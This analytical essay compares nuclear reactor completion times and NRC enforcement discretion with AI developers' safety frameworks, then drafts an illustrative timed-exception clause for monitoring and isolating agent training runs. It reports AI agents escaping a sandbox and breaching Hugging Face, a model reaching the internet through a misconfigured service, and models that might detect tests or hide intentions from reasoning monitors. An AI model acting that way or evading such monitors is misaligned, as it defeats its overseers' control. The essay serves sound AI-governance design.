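Licensees also use completion times for planned overhauls, after assessing the risk under 10 CFR 50.65(a)(4). The industry argues that doing this work at power lowers the risk of the refuelling shutdown, when the fuel still needs cooling and several systems may be taken apart at once. If mechanics overhaul a diesel while the reactor is running, the other diesel, both grid circuits and the pumps are normally available, and less work is left for the shutdown. The shutdown is also shorter, which saves the licensee a lot of money.

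Whether the total risk falls depends on the plant. At the invented plant, a five-day diesel overhaul at power adds 4.1 × 10⁻⁷ to the probability of core damage. Doing the overhaul at power instead of during the shutdown lowers the total only if five days with a diesel out of service would add more than that during the shutdown.

The crew entered the second outage at Comanche Peak deliberately when they shut down the still-running chiller to look for the leak. The NRC's risk analyst assumed that until then the crew could have recovered a failed chiller by adding refrigerant, but assumed no recovery during the leak search, when mechanics had drained the refrigerant and were replacing the fitting. Taking degraded equipment apart can therefore remove a fallback it still offers. The work was justified here because it found the fault, and it used 58 of the 72 hours.

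The main concern about planned entries is accumulated outage time, as with repeated use of risk-informed completion times. If the invented plant takes a diesel out for 70 hours six times in a year, each outage stays within normal work controls, but together they add 1.4 × 10⁻⁶ to the probability of core damage. The NRC would have considered the plant's total risk before agreeing to a permanent change with that effect, but six separate outages within the existing limit require no application.

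The signs of a weakened time limit are outages that regularly use most of the allowed time, or a second entry into the same condition soon after the first ends. Outsiders can see part of this pattern in the Mitigating Systems Performance Index, which the NRC publishes from licensees' quarterly reports. The index combines failures of diesels and four other kinds of safety system with the hours they were unavailable, and weights both by risk. It covers three years, so a recent increase in either shows up slowly.

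### Asking again

A plant that repeatedly needs relief may be failing to fix an underlying weakness. Wolf Creek has nine entries on the public list, but they don't show whether the same equipment was involved each time. That evidence has to come from maintenance and inspection records.

*Cumulative Effects of Regulation?* (Lochbaum, 2013) includes parts of a May 1997 report by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. At the Salem plant in New Jersey, the NRC had listed 43 deficiencies that the licensee had to address before restarting its reactors. All but five had existed while the plant was running, and two had persisted for six or seven years. At Millstone in Connecticut, NRC inspectors found that the licensee had marked corrective actions as finished before completing them.

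The GAO also explained that the NRC had been patient because it believed redundant systems kept the plants safe and relied heavily on licensees' promises to make repairs.

Lochbaum's collection also includes a case in which the NRC refused a further delay. Duke Energy asked for two more years to comply with a newer fire-protection standard. The NRC calculated that the delay would raise core damage frequency by about four times the most it would accept at a plant with very low total risk, and 40 times the most it would accept at a high-risk plant. Under the limits in Regulatory Guide 1.174, both comparisons imply a rise of roughly 4 × 10⁻⁵ per year. Over two years, that would add 8 × 10⁻⁵ to the probability of core damage, eight times the most the NRC would normally allow for a one-time extension of a completion time.

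The risk calculation for a Notice of Enforcement Discretion counts only the extra period, so it can miss the total risk from repeated relief. This can happen even when the usual defences are true, namely that each request was safe on its own or that the original limit was too short. If the invented plant's diesel broke down twice in a year and the NRC granted 72 extra hours each time, each request would use half of the guidance value of 5 × 10⁻⁷. Including the original 72 hours, the two breakdowns would add about 1 × 10⁻⁶. At Palo Verde, by contrast, both emergency extensions counted from the day the diesel failed.

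### Davis-Besse, 2001–02

A leak that never triggered a time limit led to a more serious failure at Davis-Besse, a pressurized-water reactor in Ohio that FirstEnergy then operated. In early 2001, workers at the Oconee plant in South Carolina found cracks around some of the nozzles, the metal tubes through which the control rods pass into the top of the reactor vessel. If a crack went all the way around the nozzle, the pressure could eject it and leave a hole in the cooling system. In August the NRC asked the plants most likely to have such cracks to inspect their nozzles by 31 December or justify waiting.

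FirstEnergy wanted to wait until its refuelling shutdown at the end of March 2002. NRC staff drafted an order requiring an earlier shutdown, but dropped it in late November after the company offered to stop on 16 February. FirstEnergy also agreed to run the reactor slightly cooler and to keep backup safety equipment available until then.

The inspection found cracked nozzles, three of which had leaked. In March, workers repairing one of the three found a cavity in the vessel head beside it. Boric acid from the leaking coolant had corroded through about six inches of steel. Only a stainless-steel lining less than half an inch thick still held the pressure.

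The NRC's own task force concluded in September 2002 that the damage had been preventable. FirstEnergy had left boric acid on the vessel head through several refuelling shutdowns. The crew had kept replacing radiation monitor filters in the containment building as rust clogged them. The NRC had some of this information but had not put it together, and neither it nor the industry had followed up earlier cases of boric acid corrosion.

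The 47-day delay probably contributed little to the cavity, which had been growing for years. The larger failure was that nobody had treated signs such as clogged filters as evidence of a leak. The specifications allow no leakage through the metal of the cooling system's boundary and give no time for repairs, so the plant would have had to reach Mode 3 within 6 hours of confirming a leak. The sign to look for is routine work that keeps treating the same symptom.

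The NRC's Inspector General reported in December 2002 that a wish to limit FirstEnergy's financial losses had largely driven the decision to wait. The Inspector General also found that the NRC had informally required absolute proof of a safety problem before it would shut down a plant, although it could order a shutdown whenever it lacked reasonable assurance that the plant was safe. Richard Meserve, then the NRC's chairman, rejected the criticism and said the decision was based on safety. The staff had also relied on FirstEnergy's account of its past inspections. In a 2006 agreement with federal prosecutors, the company admitted that employees had misled the NRC.

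The misleading information partly excuses the staff, but it does not excuse how they handled the burden of proof. A licensee that asks for a Notice of Enforcement Discretion bears that burden, but at Davis-Besse the staff were in practice looking for proof that the plant was unsafe. The agreement's end date did little good because the agreement covered a problem that nobody had yet examined.

### Fire protection and Lochbaum's contrast

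Fire protection shows how long the NRC can tolerate a known breach. Its rules date from 1980 and require, among other things, that one fire should not disable all the equipment needed to shut a reactor down. In 2004 the NRC added a risk-based alternative, the NFPA 805 standard. By October 2012 the Government Accountability Office listed 47 reactors that were moving to it. The dates for their licence applications ran from May 2008 to July 2014.

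Lochbaum inferred that these reactors complied with neither set of rules. This is probably too broad, because a plant could break the rules in some areas and comply in others. But the NRC did not dispute that there were breaches. In a 2008 briefing to the Commission, NRC staff said that fires accounted for about half of the core damage risk at operating reactors, and described a solution to the outstanding fire-protection issues as "long overdue".

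In *Cumulative Effects of Regulation?* Lochbaum wrote that the NRC formally analyzes costs and benefits before it imposes a new requirement, and that the NOED process also produces a formal analysis when a single reactor is about to violate a single specification. The NRC does no such analysis, he wrote, when it accepts that dozens of reactors do not comply with the fire rules. He compared the NRC's handling of the fire rules to a Monty Python sketch. He added that the NRC left these known breaches out of its performance ratings, while it cited the Grand Gulf plant for poor lighting in the room where its fire brigade dressed.

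NRC staff had defended the arrangement in 2006, at a meeting on a petition about the Shearon Harris plant in North Carolina. Lochbaum asked what inspectors were supposed to check at a plant that everyone knew was out of compliance. Sunil Weerakkody, an NRC branch chief, replied that there was no reason to inspect again where the staff already believed the licensee was out of compliance. He wanted inspectors to look at the fire brigade, sprinklers and other equipment where they could make a difference. This is a sensible use of inspectors' time, but it does not explain how the NRC knew that the plants could safely wait, which was Lochbaum's main complaint.

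His contrast makes the NOED process look somewhat better than it is, since the NRC may decide within hours and accept qualitative arguments. The Duke refusal also shows that the agency could analyse a delay in fire protection when it had a specific request. The contrast is strongest for breaches that no licensee had to justify individually.

### Discretion for every plant at once

In 2026 the NRC issued two memoranda instructing inspectors not to cite whole classes of violations. One addresses Lochbaum's complaint much better than the other.

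The July memorandum by Groom concerns fuses and circuit breakers that are too large for the cables they protect. If a fire damages such a cable, the current may be too low to blow the fuse but high enough to overheat the cable along its whole length. The cable could then damage others in a different part of the plant, including some needed for a safe shutdown. At FitzPatrick in New York and Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania, less than 2% of the affected cables breached the rules.

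Licensees have until 22 July 2027 to find the problem, enter it in their corrective action programmes and take any compensatory measures needed. They must then fix it by the end of their second refuelling outage after that date. Since US reactors refuel every 18 to 24 months, most of these deadlines should fall between early 2029 and mid-2031. Discretion continues beyond the deadline while the NRC reviews a timely application for an amendment or exemption. A plant that announces a move to NFPA 805 falls under the older fire-protection discretion instead. The memorandum expires at the end of 2035.

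Groom's defence is that FitzPatrick, Peach Bottom and the NRC spent several years working out how serious the violations were, when replacing the fuses and breakers would have taken a fraction of the effort. The NRC staff also made a deliberately high estimate of the risk. They multiplied the yearly chance of a fire in the control room by the chances that the crew fails to put it out, that the fault occurs and that core damage follows:

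0.0049 × 0.26 × 0.46 × 0.1 ≈ 5.9 × 10⁻⁵ per year

They compared the result with 1 × 10⁻³ per year, the level at which the NRC considers immediate action such as ordering a shutdown. The result is well below that level, but it is higher than the increase of about 4 × 10⁻⁵ per year for which the NRC refused Duke's extension. At 5.9 × 10⁻⁵ per year, a plant would reach the guidance value for a NOED in about three days, and the limit for a one-time extension with compensatory measures in about two months.

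The two figures are not equivalent, because the staff designed their estimate to exceed the risk at any US plant and expect the real values to be much lower. If the true increase were a hundredth of the estimate, five years of waiting would add about 3 × 10⁻⁶, which is above the guidance value for a NOED but within the limit for a one-time extension. The comparison with the shutdown threshold shows that the plants need not stop immediately, but not that five years is a reasonable time to replace fuses.

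Under the other memorandum, *Enforcement Guidance Memorandum (EGM) 2025-002* (Pham, 2026), the NRC stopped citing licensees for late or missing immediate reports of several non-emergency events, including the automatic start of certain safety systems and conditions that could have prevented a safety function. The Nuclear Energy Institute had petitioned in 2018 to remove all immediate non-emergency reports. In 2021 the Commission let the staff work on a narrower rule, but told them to stop if the rule would unacceptably degrade the NRC's awareness of events at plants.

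Pham justifies the discretion by arguing that the proposed rule would save money without harming safety, and by citing recent executive actions that directed agencies to reduce the burden on energy producers. This gives licensees much of the benefit of the rule before the NRC has adopted it. The discretion ends on 23 November 2026, or earlier if the rule replaces it.

| | NOED | Circuit protection | Event reports |
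|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives it | One licensee, on request | Any reactor with the fault | All power reactor licensees |
| End | Stated number of hours or days | Second refuelling outage after July 2027 | 23 November 2026 or new rule |
| Risk estimate | For the plant and period | One high estimate for all plants | None in the memorandum |
| Record of each use | Published letter | Tracking number and inspection report | None required |

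The enforcement discretion on reporting also makes other failures harder to see. Licensees must still send written reports of many events within 60 days, so a case like Comanche Peak's should still become known. But if the number of immediate notifications falls in 2026, outsiders will not be able to tell whether plants had fewer problems or reported fewer of them.

An end date helps only if the NRC keeps to it. In September 2025 the NRC's *Enforcement Manual Appendix A*, its list of temporary enforcement guidance, still included an item from April 2013 on measuring doses of a radioactive drug and one from August 2018 on portable gauges, which had "interim" in its title. The NRC removed the gauge item in July 2026, almost eight years after issuing it.

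## What an AI safety framework must settle before it can allow timed exceptions

The 72-hour limit for repairing a diesel generator is effective because the crew can test whether the diesel works and knows which mode the plant must move to if the repair overruns. Analysts can also estimate how much risk each extra day adds, and the NRC can refuse a licensee's request for more time. An AI developer that wanted a similar time limit would need some version of each of these conditions.

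Companies that build the most capable AI models publish safety frameworks, which state the safeguards they must have at each level of capability or risk. Anthropic, which makes Claude, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, stopped or delayed training in 2026. Both companies' frameworks leave room to run without a required safeguard, and neither sets a time limit for doing so.

### What the frameworks allow now

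In its first policy, from September 2023, Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next capability level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Anthropic dropped that general commitment in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic writes of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It promises to delay development and deployment in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace its entire research staff or dramatically speed up AI progress. The first is when Anthropic has clear evidence that it leads and that no competitor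 will soon have such a model. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can show that catastrophic risk is contained. If the evidence is mixed, which seems the most likely case, Anthropic may still pause but has not promised to.

Smaller departures fall under a rule about Anthropic's Risk Reports, which it publishes every three to six months. Anthropic will keep its practices in line with the latest report or "track and report noteworthy changes and deviations", generally in a later report. It should also try hard to ensure that "ongoing (as opposed to temporary) changes" do not significantly increase risk. The rule therefore states no limit on how long a temporary deviation can last or how much risk it can add, and the public may learn of it months later. A reactor licensee, by comparison, has 60 days to report that it operated outside its specifications.

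OpenAI's exception applies if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In that case, "we may adjust our requirements," the company wrote in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the post that announced version 2 of its framework. OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would still keep its safeguards at a more protective level.

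These conditions overlap with those for a Notice of Enforcement Discretion (NOED), which also requires a risk assessment and a public explanation. But unlike a NOED, which the NRC grants for a stated number of hours or days, OpenAI's clause has no end date, and OpenAI itself judges whether it has met the conditions.

OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it would revise the framework. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes new requirements, including safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough, and a safety review before a model moves to the next stage of development. These requirements govern when a model may advance, but they do not settle what happens if a safeguard fails after that.

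The safety chapter of the EU's July 2025 Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is stricter in form. Developers that sign it agree to proceed with a model only if they have judged its serious risks acceptable. But they make that judgement themselves, and the code doesn't set a time limit for repairs either.

### A safeguard whose working state can be tested

The nearest equivalent in Anthropic's policy to a diesel generator's start test is its plan to keep classifier guards, models that screen requests and answers for dangerous content, "at least as robust as our initial Constitutional Classifiers". A tester could attack the old and new guards and compare how often the attacks succeed, but the policy sets no method, pass mark or interval for such a test.

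Anthropic has moved away from listing safeguards for future capability levels because it found a specific list "overly rigid". It now asks for a strong argument that the risk is low. This is reasonable, since the best tests and defences change every few months and a fixed list could oblige it to maintain the wrong ones. However, an operator can declare a diesel generator inoperable at a specific time, while an argument has no clear working state, so it is hard to say when it stopped being strong.

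OpenAI's framework has a related weakness, according to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of version 2. The sections on safeguards do not specify how much assurance OpenAI needs that the safeguards work. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework calls for a review of the safety case before an external launch once a model reaches one of the framework's critical capability levels. Such a review shows that the safeguards were adequate at launch, but not whether they are still working.

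Monitoring is a better candidate for an LCO. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped their sandbox, an isolated computing environment, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI then expanded its monitoring. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token (a word or part of a word) and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. For models at least as capable as its Sol model, OpenAI requires this monitoring during all reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and all evaluations that involve tools. It estimates that the monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored.

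A requirement like this can be checked, because each run either has the monitor attached or does not. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that OpenAI tested the monitor by replaying the July incident. The monitor raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left the sandbox, more than 30 hours before they had breached Hugging Face in the original incident. In September, a model in training exploited a misconfigured address-lookup service to reach the internet. The monitor flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

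The replay is weaker evidence than the September alert because OpenAI already knew what the monitor had to find. It is still a useful regular test, much like the monthly start of a diesel generator, which does not reproduce an accident either.

Two features of AI safeguards make testing harder. First, some failures are silent. If a developer tests its sandbox once a week and a gap opens at a random moment, the gap will be three and a half days old on average when the test finds it. OpenAI has teams of its strongest models continuously trying to escape, which should shorten that time. Second, an AI model, unlike a diesel generator, may be able to recognise a test. Anthropic warns that AI systems "may increasingly have the ability to detect and manipulate testing", so a model could behave well in the test and badly afterwards.

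The reactor rules also rely on a second train, or set of safety equipment, that can perform the whole safety function alone. OpenAI uses different layers, including sandboxing, monitoring and alignment (training the model to behave as intended), and no layer fully replaces another. A developer would have to show that the remaining layers were enough for the given model and task before allowing one to be out of service.

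The July incident shows what can go wrong when several safeguards are missing. OpenAI had deliberately made the models less likely to refuse cyberattack requests so that it could measure their capabilities, which resembles taking a working diesel generator out of service for planned maintenance. But the model that escaped was also unmonitored, as The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reports, so only the sandbox was left to contain it. A nuclear licensee would have had to check the remaining equipment before starting the work. OpenAI could adopt the same rule without calculating risk.

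A single weakness may also defeat several layers at once, as bad fuel can disable two diesel generators. OpenAI's monitors rely partly on reading the model's written reasoning, so a model that learned to hide its intentions could get past them and might also pass the alignment tests.

### A defined fallback state

OpenAI's November post divides a model's life into research, internal deployment (when employees use it for practical work) and external deployment. These stages could serve the same purpose as a reactor's modes. A model that lost a safeguard needed for public use could go back to internal use, and one that lost a safeguard needed for internal use could go back to the sandbox.

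OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) already defined one fallback. If a model reached Critical, the highest level, the company was to halt further development until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI determined that a new model, Astra, might have critical cyber capabilities. By 18 August, some Astra training and evaluation was running under its strictest security requirements, while a significant number of other workloads remained paused. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the Critical rating. The halt ends once OpenAI decides it has specified the safeguards, so the clause only weakly limits how soon work can resume.

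The pauses of 2026 went further than this clause, but the developers mostly worked out the terms as they went:

| Work stopped or delayed | Length | Condition for starting |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July: use of frontier models in research clusters for runs that could execute code or use internet-capable tools | Varied; some workloads were still paused on 18 August | Each workload had to meet security requirements that OpenAI wrote after the incident |
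| OpenAI, summer: reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment | Two weeks | OpenAI used the time to harden its systems and extend monitoring; it published no criterion |
| OpenAI, summer: its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Still on hold on 18 August, with no restart date given | More evidence from smaller runs; no stated threshold |
| OpenAI, September: training and evaluation of its most capable models | Open-ended when announced | OpenAI's confidence in additional safeguards |
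| Anthropic, November: pretraining (the first training stage) of its next model | At least six weeks, to January 2027 | Anthropic's satisfaction with its progress on safety |

None of these pauses had a published restart test that an outsider could have applied. The pauses still had some value, and OpenAI could hardly have written the security requirements before it knew how the agents had escaped. A reactor licensee also has to diagnose a failure before it can fix it, but it knows from the start what counts as fixed because the surveillance test is in its licence.

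Anthropic's training delay was voluntary and did not follow an incident, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. The company delayed training mainly to secure the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and to improve the model's alignment. It will extend the delay if it is not satisfied by January, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

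The best existing model for a timed exception is a rule about alarms in OpenAI's August post. If OpenAI's monitor detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. If they "cannot conclusively determine within 30 minutes" that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The rule sets the time limit, the fallback and the burden of proof in advance. At Davis-Besse, the NRC staff in effect put the burden of proof on the case for shutting down. However, OpenAI's rule applies only when a working monitor raises an alarm, and the post sets no time limit for operating while the monitor is out of order.

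Stopping a run does not remove every hazard, just as a shut-down reactor still has to be cooled. The weights remain on the developer's computers, where someone could steal them, so security has to stay in force. Stopping safely may also require equipment that is unavailable, as at McGuire, where the shutdown itself might have required the broken pumps. OpenAI expects AI models to drive most of its security work soon, including defence against other models, so switching off all its strongest models as a fallback might also switch off the monitors.

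### What stopping costs

Shutting down a reactor carries physical risk, which is the main justification for letting it run without some of its safety equipment. Pausing a training run carries no real equivalent risk. Developers save copies of a model as they train it, so they can usually resume from the last copy, and no one outside the company depends on a model that is still being trained. On this ground alone, the default for training should be to stop at once and repair the failed safeguard.

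The argument for leniency is about competition. Anthropic writes that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, its chief executive, Amodei (2026), calls stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build the technology first. He also argues that a six-week delay is very substantial when leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports a similar complaint from OpenAI, that pausing put it at a competitive disadvantage and that it did not know whether other laboratories applied comparable standards.

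This argument has some force against a long pause by one company, but very little against a short one. Anthropic decided it could accept a delay of at least six weeks, which is fourteen times as long as a three-day stop to repair a monitor. Its shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced the delay. Other news may have moved them, but the rise does not suggest that investors thought the delay would be ruinous.

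A developer might cite a rival's conduct as a reason to go without a safeguard. Like a request for a NOED in severe weather, this argument rests on harm outside the facility. In severe weather, the licensee may not declare the emergency itself. The same rule would be sensible for the developer, because it gains commercially from believing that its rivals are reckless.

Withdrawing a deployed service is closer to shutting down a reactor, because businesses may have built the model into their work, and a hospital or a network security team could lose a tool it relies on with no notice. The harm depends on how the model is used, but it is a reason to allow some time for repairs.

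Full withdrawal is rarely the only choice, however. The developer could turn off the model's access to tools, limit the model to vetted customers or send users to an older one. In plans published in October 2024, Anthropic said that if it could not immediately fix a jailbreak (a technique for getting around safeguards), it would adjust the model's instructions to reinforce the safety limits. In reactor terms this is a compensatory measure, and a framework could require it while the developer works on a fix.

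Timed exceptions therefore make the most sense for deployed services and the least for new training runs. Little in current practice supports giving a training run a longer exception than a deployed service on the grounds that training is expensive.

### An estimate of risk that grows with time

The NRC estimates the risk an outage adds by multiplying the rise in core damage frequency by the length of the outage. AI frameworks mostly set their thresholds by what a model can do. Anthropic's policy requires its Risk Reports to assess the risk that remains after safeguards, but it does not require a rate per day. Without that rate, an assessment cannot show whether a second day without a monitor is acceptable.

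AI developers may be far from being able to estimate such a rate. In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that its Claude Opus 4.6 model had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but said that ruling this out was becoming more difficult and required more subjective assessments than it would like (Anthropic 2026, online version history). A developer that struggles to decide which side of a threshold a model is on will struggle even more to estimate the yearly chance of a catastrophe with and without one safeguard.

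It could measure something narrower. Suppose monitoring at an invented developer stops *v* serious violations per agent-day, meaning one AI agent working for one day. If the monitor is down for *t* days while *n* agents are working, the expected number of uncaught violations is

added violations = *v* × *n* × *t*

If *v* is one in 2,000 per agent-day and 400 agents are working, a six-hour outage covers 100 agent-days, so the expected number is 0.05. With 4,000 agents, it would reach 0.05 in 36 minutes.

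A reactor has one core and a fixed maximum power, so hours are a fair measure of its exposure to risk during an outage. An AI developer can start thousands more copies of a model while a safeguard is out of service, so a limit in hours does little to limit risk unless the framework also caps the number of agents or counts in agent-days.

The formula counts violations, but nobody knows what fraction of them would lead to severe harm. The rate *v* also applies only to a particular model doing particular work, and it could be badly out of date within months because the next model may be much more capable. WPXI reported that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier.

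A reactor crew knows after an uneventful outage that no accident has happened, but a developer whose monitoring failed for a day may not know whether an agent copied something out during that time. The risk continues after the safeguard is restored, so the developer should have to review everything that happened during the gap.

The replay of the July incident suggests another way to set the allowed outage time. The agents took more than 30 hours to go from escape to breach. If a similar escape happened just as the monitor failed, and the monitor came back four hours later and read the saved logs, the developer would still have more than a day to intervene. An outage of a few hours may therefore be tolerable if logging continues. This estimate rests on one incident, and a stronger model could move much faster.

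An AI framework could set a first, short time limit without a good risk estimate, since most reactor completion times did not start from a risk calculation either. The NRC did, however, have a clear requirement and a second train of equipment. An AI framework could begin in the same way, with limits of hours and a ban on extending them until someone can calculate the risk of doing so.

The time rules that developers now favour set a minimum wait before the next step. Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before it uses the model for research on improving future ones. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* reports that Amodei wants a legal wait of 60 to 90 days, and compares the company's own wait to a control rod, the device that slows a reactor's chain reaction. Anthropic has no rule like a completion time, which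 limits how long a plant may stay in a degraded state.

### An outside body that can refuse

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decide whether a risk assessment is adequate. If a decision to go ahead relies heavily on the argument that competitors' models pose similar risks anyway, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body with a role in its governance, must also approve the Risk Report. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group may review its decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. All of these people can say no, but they all belong to the developer's structure.

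Anthropic's first safety policy required evaluations every three months. In 2024 it finished one round three days late, disclosed the delay, said that the extra time had produced better evaluations, and extended the interval to six months. A reactor's technical specifications would have allowed the delay, because they let a plant run a test late by up to 25% of its interval, or about three weeks for a three-month interval. Both systems have loosened their testing rules over the years, but a nuclear licensee needs the NRC's agreement to double an interval, while Anthropic could do it alone.

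Anthropic's policy requires at least one outside reviewer when a Risk Report covers a highly capable model and the public version omits information that a safety researcher would consider important. Reviewers see an almost complete report and have 30 days to comment publicly on its reasoning. A separate third party checks about once a year whether Anthropic followed its procedures. Neither the reviewers nor the third party can stop anything, and a 30-day review is much too slow to deal with a broken safeguard.

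Embedded evaluators come closer. Amodei proposed in September 2026 that companies give independent experts continuing access like that of an employee. The experts would examine safety practices, investigate incidents and publish their findings, with limited confidentiality restrictions, according to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI*. Anthropic has since begun working with such evaluators. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, welcomes this but argues that the laboratories have not given evaluators the full access they promised, because the companies also want to protect their intellectual property. He also worries that auditors may find problems without being able to compel anyone to fix them.

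Embedded evaluators would be most useful in the role of the NRC's resident inspectors, who check a licensee's statements on site before a manager elsewhere decides. They could confirm that the other safeguards are working and that the repair is real. There would still be no one in the manager's role to decide whether to allow the exception.

State laws do not fill this gap. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it, but no official has to approve a departure. Anthropic addresses such laws in separate compliance documents, and OpenAI (2026) published its own Frontier Governance Framework for the Californian and EU rules in May. A timed exception in one of those documents could have legal effect, since a departure within the time limit might then count as compliance, as it does under LCO 3.0.2.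 If the developer could also extend the time limit by itself, it would in effect be granting itself enforcement discretion.

The European Commission has more power, because under the EU AI Act it can tell a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model that poses serious risks, and can fine a developer that does not comply. But it acts on problems as it finds them, and the Act creates no procedure for a developer to ask in advance for a few more days.

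In June 2026 Amodei called for a US agency, similar to the Federal Aviation Administration, that could block or withdraw dangerous models, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. OpenAI's later proposal for industry-wide limits on capability doesn't specify how the limits would be enforced or what governments would do. It suggests basing them partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist concedes that perplexity values are hard to compare between laboratories. Outsiders also cannot verify the values OpenAI has published.

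An agency with the power to block a model would still need to work fast. The NRC can decide on a NOED within hours because its inspectors already know the plant, its analysts already have a risk model and the request follows a fixed list of points. An AI regulator without that preparation would either refuse every request or take the developer's word. Until a regulator has both the power and the preparation, a framework is safer with a time limit that no one can extend.

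## Drafting a timed exception for an AI safety framework

The following illustrative clause applies the reactor pattern to one AI safeguard requirement. The developer, hours and limits are all invented. The clause covers agent training runs with tool access, in which AI agents learn by carrying out tasks and can run code or use other programs. While such a run is active, its network isolation and the monitoring of its agents must both work.

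A developer loses little by pausing a training run, so a long exception is hard to justify. The clause therefore allows time for repairs only when part of the monitoring fails, and any fault in the isolation leads to a pause. A deployed service might justify longer times.

### Related proposals

Some published proposals contain parts of such a clause. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) describes safety arguments that hold only while a system stays within tested limits. A system that leaves those limits moves to a safe or degraded state, for example by halting or handing over to a person. This is a fallback state, but the system enters it as soon as the breach is detected, with no time allowed for repairs. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) recommends that a developer commit to pausing development or deployment if it cannot reach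 its required level of control, and to staying paused until its controls are sufficient.

Other deadlines give the developer more freedom when the time ends, whereas a reactor licensee has less. One example is Anthropic's 14-day wait before it uses a new model to improve later ones. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticizes another, a plan for CAISI, a US government body, to evaluate models before release. CAISI could not block a release, and the developer could go ahead if the evaluation was late.

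Anthropic also sets target dates for its safety goals, but its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* shows that the company can modify a goal as well as complete it. Anthropic finished one goal, an automated method for finding jailbreaks, almost three months early.

### The requirement and its tests

The clause begins with the equivalent of an LCO:

> While an agent training run with tool access is active, network isolation and monitoring must both be working in its environment.

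The word "working" needs a definition that staff can apply at any hour. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that a US law of 2022 on reporting cyber incidents still has no settled definition of a reportable incident. The clause avoids a similar dispute by defining each safeguard through a test:

- Isolation is working if a program inside the environment tries every hour to reach the internet and the developer's other systems, by every method on a list, and always fails.
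- Monitoring is working if it logs everything the agents do and if a planted violation, inserted every hour, brings an alert to the person on call within 15 minutes.

The planted violation tests the whole monitoring chain. Business Today reports that OpenAI's monitoring has three layers: probes that look for patterns in a model's internal activity, reviewer models that examine its reasoning and tool use, and investigative agents that can read the full record. Testing each layer separately could miss a broken connection between layers or an alert that nobody received.

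A known fault counts as a failed test, even if nobody has run the test. The NRC has the same rule for reactor equipment. Without this rule, staff who knew that the monitor was broken could wait until it failed its next test before responding.

### The Conditions and their time limits

| Condition | State of the safeguards | Required action | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Monitoring partly down, logs complete, isolation working | Test isolation, then repeat hourly | 30 minutes |
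| A | | Screen the unscreened logs by another method, then repeat hourly | 1 hour |
| A | | Restore monitoring | 4 hours or 50 agent-days |
| B | Isolation down in any environment, monitoring working | Pause the runs in that environment | 5 minutes |
| B | | Show that other environments do not share the fault, or pause their runs too | 1 hour |
| C | Isolation down in any environment and monitoring partly down | Pause every run | 5 minutes |
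| D | Developer has missed an action or time in A or B | Pause the affected runs | 5 minutes |

A developer with 300 agents would reach both limits for restoring monitoring at the same time, but one with 4,000 agents would have only 18 minutes. At the rate assumed earlier, one serious violation per 2,000 agent-days, 50 agent-days would include on average 0.025 violations that full monitoring would have caught. The real figure should be lower because some of the monitoring still works.

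The developer could pause the runs in Condition A as well. The exception allows a few hours instead because small monitoring faults are likely to be common, and complete logs let the developer check later what the monitor missed. If every brief fault stopped the runs, staff would be tempted to argue that a faulty monitor was still working.

Five minutes is short by reactor standards, but the NRC's template gives a crew the same time to correct a breach of the pressure safety limit when the reactor is already shut down. Five minutes also looks achievable for a developer. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that OpenAI can stop the output of its research runs within 35 seconds of an instruction.

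### The default, the bar on new runs and the fallback state

The table does not cover every failure. For example, no Condition describes monitoring that is completely down while isolation still works. A default rule deals with such cases:

> If the developer does not meet the requirement and no Condition describes the situation, or if nobody can establish within 30 minutes which Condition applies, the developer must pause every run within 5 minutes.

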